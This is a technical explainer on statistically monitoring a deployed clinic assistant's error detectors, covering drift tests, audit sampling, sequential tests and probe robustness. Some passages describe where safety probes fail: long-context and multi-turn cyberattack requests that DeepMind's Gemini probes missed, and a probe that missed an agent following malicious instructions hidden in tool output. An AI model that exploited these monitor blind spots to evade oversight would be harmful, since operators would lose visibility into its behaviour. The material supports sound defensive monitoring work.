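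Self-consistent errors are a particular problem for these estimates. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), agreement can rise under distribution shift even when predictions are consistently wrong. If the model repeats the same medical misconception in all ten samples, an ATC estimate based on semantic entropy will count that answer as correct.

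It may be easier to identify the worst domains than to estimate their error rates. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to predict the errors of four text classifiers across 15 domains. Ranking the domains by these predictions matched the classifiers' true accuracy better than ranking them by the size of the drift. The prediction-based rankings were more reliable when accuracy varied widely between domains and when the predicted errors matched the classifiers' actual mistakes. A company with several groups of users could use such a ranking to decide whose answers to check first.

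### When an office changes hands

Suppose the clinic's visitors often ask who runs the local health authority. The model gives the correct name in all ten samples, and the probe's score is low. Then a new director takes over. Visitors still ask the question in the same words, and the model still gives the same name with the same confidence, but the answer is now wrong.

This is concept shift, as with the outdated advice on urinary tract infections. Every input and score is the same as on Monday, so no test in this section can detect the error, and every estimate in the table gives the same error rate as before. Collecting more questions would help only if the traffic changed, for example because visitors started asking about the new director.

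Garg and colleagues prove that this limit holds generally. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, nobody can determine a model's accuracy on the new inputs without an assumption that specifies how inputs relate to correct answers. The director's retirement changes that relation, so the company needs outside information, such as news of the appointment or a new label for the answer.

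The alarm can also go off when a change is harmless. If the clinic's website starts putting "Question from a patient:" before every message, all the embeddings may move and trigger the alarm, even if the model answers as well as before. Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although the two sets are supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, but this doesn't harm the classifier.

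Whether a shift is harmful also depends on the detector. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) trained detectors on three sets of general questions and tested them on biomedical questions from BioASQ. With Qwen3 14B, SAPLMA, the multilayer accuracy probe, had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.82 when trained on BioASQ itself. A second probe, which used only the part of the answer's hidden state orthogonal to the question's, had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.78 when trained on BioASQ. A drift test on the questions would give the same result for both detectors, although the first is little better than chance on BioASQ and the second works almost as well as if it had been trained there.

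In the same experiment, switching to biomedical questions shifted the part of the answer's hidden state along the question's direction the most, and the part at right angles to it the least. This held for Qwen3 14B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A drift test should therefore be more sensitive to new topics if it monitors the part along the question's direction, while the part at right angles is a better input for a probe that has to keep working on those topics.

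### False alarms

A daily test at the 5% level gives a false alarm on one day in 20 on average. Over 30 independent daily tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the company tests seven signals every day for a month, it runs 210 tests, and a Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.05/210, or about 0.0002. A permutation test then needs at least 4,199 shuffles, because fewer can't produce a p-value that low. The stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect.

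According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), monitoring software for language models has settled on KS tests and the Population Stability Index (PSI). The PSI divides a signal into bins and adds up

(qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of reference and new data in bin i. A common rule raises an alarm above 0.2, but with ten bins and 50 new answers, chance alone produces an average of about 0.18.

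*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no real change. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records, it raised one on an average of 1.6 days. KS tests gave at most 0.4 days of false alarms and detected up to 90% of drift days when one of the 14 variables changed. MMD gave few false alarms but almost never detected the change, probably because the other variables diluted it. Singh says a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it. The KS false alarm figures are also well below the 1.5 days expected from a single test at the 5% level, so they may be too optimistic.

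A test designed for continuous monitoring limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. One kind, an e-process, keeps a running measure of the evidence for a change, starting at 1. While nothing changes, its expected value never exceeds 1 and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so 20 can serve as the alarm level. *Who Drifted* (2026) used an e-process to look for changes in a judge, a language model that grades answers. The e-process raised false alarms in 3% of streams and detected 83% to 100% of the real changes, depending on the change. A rolling z-test, which the paper describes as the industry default, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% of those from the other.

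Large samples make trivial differences statistically significant. Suppose the share of health questions rises from 10% to 10.5%. With 1,000 questions in each period, the p-value is about 0.7. With 100,000 in each, it is about 0.0002, although the difference would hardly affect the error rate. A busy service should also require a minimum size of change before it raises an alarm.

Weekly cycles can also set off alarms. If parents mostly ask about fevers at weekends, a test that compares Saturday with an ordinary weekday will detect a real but familiar difference. Comparing Saturdays with earlier Saturdays, or whole weeks with whole weeks, avoids this. A permutation test also assumes that questions are independent. If one visitor sends 30 follow-up questions about the same drug, the company should keep them together when it shuffles the data, or the test will count them as 30 independent pieces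 of evidence.

### The reference window and detection delay

The result of a drift test depends on what it compares the new data with. A comparison with last week's data can detect a sudden change but miss a gradual one. If the share of health questions rises by one percentage point a week, each step is too small to notice in 1,000 questions, but the share is 30 points higher after 30 weeks. A comparison with the calibration set would detect the total change, and it is more relevant because the company chose its threshold on that set. After recalibrating, the company should also replace the reference data, or the test will keep flagging the same change.

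*Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) shows how much the choice of reference can matter when detecting that a conversation has turned towards fraud. With a fixed set of normal messages as the reference, the detector flagged 93% of the 316 conversations that changed, with a median delay of two messages, but also 35% of the 84 that didn't. With a moving window of earlier messages from the same conversation, it flagged 99% of the unchanged ones. The moving window may do better on a week of an assistant's traffic, which is much longer than a single conversation.

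Waiting for more data reduces false alarms but lets more wrong answers through in the meantime. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as this trade-off, and notes that the model, the retrieved documents and the refusal policy can change as well as the questions. The delay can be long for a small service. If the clinic's visitors ask 50 questions a day, collecting 1,000 takes 20 days. Even with 1,000 images, Rabanser and colleagues' best approach detected small shifts only 40% of the time.

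With a few labelled answers, it is possible to test whether a shift is harmful, though the alarm can still come late. In a question-answering experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), the error rate passed its limit at step 280. A method that combined a few human labels with model predictions raised the alarm at about step 500 and kept the false-alarm rate below 15%. The standard method raised the alarm at about step 530.

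## Measuring errors and rechecking detectors after deployment

Drift tests can't detect an answer that has gone out of date, such as the name of the health authority's former director, so the company has to check live answers. It draws a random set of them, called an audit sample, and checks whether each is correct. These checks also show whether the new questions behind a drift alarm are causing more errors.

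### Drawing the sample

Flagged answers are the easiest to collect because people may review them anyway. But the company can't estimate how many errors the detector misses from flagged answers alone, so it also has to check answers that passed.

A simple random sample includes both kinds but may contain few answers on new topics. The company can instead check a larger share of the answers it worries about, then weight each checked answer by the number of live answers it represents. Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions in a month and the company checks 400 of the answers.

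| Group | Answers | Checked | Wrong | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, familiar topics | 8,500 | 200 | 8 | 42.5 | 340 |
| Passed, new topics | 500 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 300 |

Without weights, the error rate would be 58 in 400, or 14.5%. The weighted estimate is 740 errors in 10,000 answers, or 7.4%. From the same sample, an estimated 440 of the 9,000 answers that passed are wrong, a residual risk of 4.9%, and the detector caught an estimated 300 of the 740 errors, or 41%. One in five of the answers that passed on new topics is wrong, which can't be seen from the overall residual risk.

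Sampling new topics more heavily yields 100 labels for them here, compared with about 20 from a simple random sample of 400. It hardly improves the overall estimate, whose standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with either method.

The weights remove the bias only if every live answer had a known, non-zero chance of selection, so the system should log that chance when it selects an answer. User complaints don't meet this condition, although they can reveal individual errors.

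### How many answers to check

Suppose the company accepts a residual risk of 5% and wants to detect a rise to 8%. It uses a one-sided test at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of passed answers it has to check, drawn at random, is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is 0.05 and p₁ is 0.08. This gives (0.587/0.03)², or about 383. The test raises an alarm if at least 27 of the 383 answers are wrong.

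The number of answers needed depends heavily on the size of the rise. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 43 answers, while detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 3,100. These figures assume the old rate of 5% is known exactly. If the company estimated the old rate from a sample as large as the new one, it would need about 830 answers in each to detect a rise from 5% to 8%.

### Testing as labels arrive

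At 20 checks a day, 383 answers take about 19 days, and the company will want to see results sooner. As with drift tests, repeating an ordinary test every day would cause too many false alarms, and correcting for the number of tests would make each one less sensitive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a sequential test that avoids both problems.

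The test computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the calibration data and a lower bound on the live error rate, and the lower bound is valid at every moment simultaneously. The alarm condition is

lower bound on live error rate > upper bound on old error rate + tolerance.

If the true increase in the error rate stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a level the operator chooses, such as 5%. This holds for any kind of shift, even if labels arrive late or in batches. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than that. The test is therefore better than a drift test at ignoring harmless changes.

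If the limit is fixed, the company can instead use an e-process like the one used for drift tests. To test for a residual risk above 5%, it multiplies the running evidence by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 for each wrong answer and by 0.92/0.95 = 0.968 for each right one, and again raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. On average, this takes roughly 400 checked answers if the risk is 8% from the start, and roughly 75 if it is 15%. The company can run a separate test for each group in its audit, since all answers within a group have the same chance of selection.

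Both tests respond slowly to a change that follows a long good period. When the error rate can vary over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas test its average since monitoring began. If 1,000 checked answers have an error rate of 5% and the rate then rises to 8%, it takes another 2,000 answers for the average to reach 7%. To detect such changes sooner, they suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The average time to a false alarm is then at least 1/δ steps, where δ is the false-alarm level of each test. With one new test a week and δ = 5%, that average is at least 20 weeks.

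*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends this approach to operators without live labels. But such methods need assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate, according to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The person or model that checks the answers also makes mistakes, and these change the measured error rate:

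measured rate = true rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true rate) × share of right answers marked wrong.

The web-search labelling procedure that Obeso and colleagues used caught 81% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. A judge with those rates would measure an error rate of 19.3% when the true rate is 5%, and 21.2% when it is 8%. Because the measured difference is about 2 points instead of 3, detecting it would take about 2,600 checks, compared with 383 for a judge that made no mistakes.

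The company can correct a model judge with a few expert labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* estimates the error rate as

η × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers) + experts' rate on the checked answers − η × (judge's rate on the checked answers),

where η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose the judge marks 19% of 5,000 answers wrong. On another 200 answers that experts also check, the judge marks 20% wrong and the experts 6%. With η = 1, the estimate is 19% + 6% − 20% = 5%.

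This estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge adds noise. If 6% of answers are wrong and the judge has the 81% and 16% rates above, setting η = 1 gives a less precise estimate than using the expert labels alone. The best value of η, about 0.23, reduces the variance by at most 15% compared with using those labels alone. A judge that detected 95% of errors and wrongly marked 2% of correct answers as errors could reduce it by about 70%. The company should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on its own traffic before relying on it to save expert time.

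None of this corrects the experts' own mistakes. A reviewer who relies on the 2011 advice about urinary tract infections will mark an outdated answer as right. It would be sensible to have two people check some of the same answers, and to hide the detector's score so that it doesn't influence them.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their labels record whether a request is harmful rather than whether an answer is wrong, but these probes, like others, had trouble with new inputs.

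Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and tested on very long ones, in which the request came before, after or between the contents of code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares five ways of combining token scores into a single score for each prompt.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
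|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Average with learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores fails on a long prompt because the harmful part is such a small fraction of it. Suppose 50 tokens score 8 and the rest score −1. The average is 3.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but almost −1 in a prompt of 100,000. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but among a million harmless tokens a few are likely to score high by chance. An average over ten neighbouring tokens is high only if several of them score high.

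Training on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token version for further tests, although it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation.

The paper also tests a two-stage design, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though most of the confidence intervals overlap. In the paper's main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted error, at 2.0%, compared with 2.5% for one of the probes. This doesn't match the paper's claim that the same probe outperformed every language model.

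A similar shift would occur if the clinic's assistant began retrieving whole guidelines instead of short passages. A probe that averages over all tokens would be at particular risk, so the company should test its detector on long prompts before making the change.

### Updating or compressing the model

The operator knows about its own changes in advance, so it can test them before users see them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that only looked unsafe. Duan then updated the models and applied the old probes to the new hidden states.

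Compressing the weights lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with small adapters did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning an already compressed model did so in 54%. The effect also varied by task. Across all the updates, drops this large occurred in 57% of cases for personal information but in only 8% for telling requests that only seem unsafe from truly unsafe ones.

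The new hidden states usually still contained the information, since newly trained probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped states. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. For personal information, it restored the AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

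An accuracy probe may be harder to repair because correctness labels can change with the model's answers. Duan's labels describe the prompt, and a harmful request stays harmful when the model changes. The company could use the map as a temporary repair, but it would still need to grade new answers to find out whether the repair worked.

A threshold set before compression may also be unsafe afterward, even if AUROC falls only slightly. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiments, changes in compression and temperature broke error guarantees even though the exam questions stayed the same.

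### Numerical precision and batch size

Servers process several users' questions together in a batch, and the batch size can slightly change the results because it can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a different total. The effect is larger in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, than in 32-bit arithmetic.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how changing the batch size or precision affected 768 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The probes classified film reviews by sentiment and text messages as spam or not. On the prompt's last token, these changes never moved a probe's accuracy by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.08% of individual verdicts changed.

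After the model had generated 20 tokens, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because the model had written different text. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 could change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chose, and by the 20th token the text of the two runs differed in 25% of cases. Across all the changes of setting, 12.9% of verdicts at that token flipped when the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% when it hadn't. With 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts.

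Average accuracy at the 20th token changed by only 0.31 points, because changes in one direction mostly cancelled changes in the other. An operator comparing two server settings should therefore count how many individual verdicts differ. Khatri tested batches of only 4 to 16, and classifying reviews or spam is probably easier than detecting wrong answers, so an accuracy probe's verdicts may be less stable.

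Running a question again may produce a different answer, so audit reviewers need the text that the user saw. Precision can also cause outright failure. In the 16-bit format float16, Gemma 3 4B produced invalid numbers in every upper-layer hidden state that Khatri recorded. A simple check for such values would catch this.

### Moving a probe to another model

Replacing the language model usually means training a new probe. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this by comparing each question with 300 fixed examples, called anchors, which they run through both the old and the new model. For each question, they join the hidden states from all layers into one vector and compute its angle to each anchor's vector. The probe receives these 300 angles, so its input has the same size and order on every model. Setting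 up a new model requires one pass over the anchors and no labels.

The test closest to error detection used competition mathematics problems and four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B). After a model had generated 128 tokens, a probe predicted whether its solution would be correct. An ordinary probe trained on the target model had an average AUROC of 0.779, and an anchor-based probe trained on a different model reached 0.780. When the test problems were changed to simpler arithmetic word problems, the anchor-based probe's AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe tested on the same model it was trained on.

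The probe failed to transfer to GPT-OSS 20B on the competition problems, with an AUROC of 0.524. A probe trained on that model's own answers reached about 0.785, so the signal was present but the original probe didn't detect it. Bakker and Louizos found strong transfer to the same model on multiple-choice trivia, where the probe predicted which option was correct rather than whether the model would choose it. Good transfer on one of these tasks therefore did not imply good transfer on the other.

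An operator needs labels to recognize a failure like this, but a modest number is enough. With 200 graded answers, 50 of them wrong, an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.04, small enough to distinguish it easily from 0.52. Anchors can save the operator from labeling answers to train a new probe, but testing the probe still requires labeled answers.

The effect of a new system prompt is harder to predict. Bakker and Louizos found that a shorter prompt changed the transferred probes' AUROC on trivia by only about one percentage point, but Poulis and colleagues found that adding an instruction could make existing probes much less accurate. Neither experiment changed the documents an assistant retrieves. New documents can change which answers the model gets right, how long its prompts are and how much its samples agree, so it seems prudent to test a new retrieval source as thoroughly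 as a new model.

### A minimum monitoring arrangement

Official guidance leaves most of the details to the operator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published Rao, Keller and colleagues' *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (2026) after three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. The publication describes categories of monitoring and unsolved problems, and quotes practitioners' repeated requests for guidance on methods. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, but doesn't prescribe a sample size or statistical test.

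For each question, a small service like the clinic's assistant should log its text, the answer, whether the answer passed, the detector's score and the threshold. It should also record the versions of the model, system prompt and documents, the temperature and precision, and the probability that the answer would be selected for the audit. Medical questions are sensitive, so the company also needs limits on who can read these logs and how long it keeps them.

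| Check | When | What an alarm triggers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift test on questions and scores | Weekly | Label about 100 answers from the group that changed | Evidence for the tests, mostly from images and classifiers; judgment for the schedule and the number |
| Audit of live answers, with a sequential test | About 100 answers a week, tested as labels arrive | Measure the AUROC, then recalibrate or retrain | Mathematical guarantee on false alarms; judgment for the limit and the number |
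| Old and new versions run on the same stored questions | Before any change to the model, prompt, documents or server settings | Postpone the change until the detector passes | Evidence for fine-tuning, prompts and precision; judgment for documents |
| Review of facts that can expire | Monthly, and when a guideline changes | Correct the documents or withhold the answer | Judgment |

If an expert needs three minutes per answer, the audit takes about five hours a week. The third check can take less time, because graders only need to review answers whose meaning has changed since the last version.

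The labels determine which repair to try. If the residual risk has risen but the detector's AUROC on the new questions is close to its old value, a new threshold may be enough. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the minimum number of labels needed to set one. To be 95% confident that a threshold flags at most 5% of correct answers, an operator needs at least 59 independent correct answers, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 1% limit requires 299. For the 5% limit, split conformal calibration needs only 19, but it guarantees the rate only on average over possible calibration sets. If half of the clinic's answers are wrong, the company has to grade about 118 to find 59 correct ones.

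A high AUROC isn't enough evidence that the new threshold works. Gao used a probe to predict when a Qwen2.5 7B agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate it caught none of 38 cases. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave about 19% to 20% on the test data. The company should therefore check a new threshold on labelled answers that weren't used to choose that threshold. It should also decide whether to limit false alarms per answer or per conversation. If a conversation has ten correct answers, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

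If the AUROC has fallen close to 0.5, the company can retrain its probe with labels from the clinic, or switch to semantic entropy if that still ranks the answers well in the same audit. A few hundred varied labels may be enough for retraining, as they were for Liu and colleagues' probes. Until the repaired detector passes a test on new answers, the assistant should decline the affected questions or send them to a person. If the wrong answers come from an outdated fact that the model repeats confidently, the company has to correct the model or its documents, because retraining the detector would not give the assistant the right answer.
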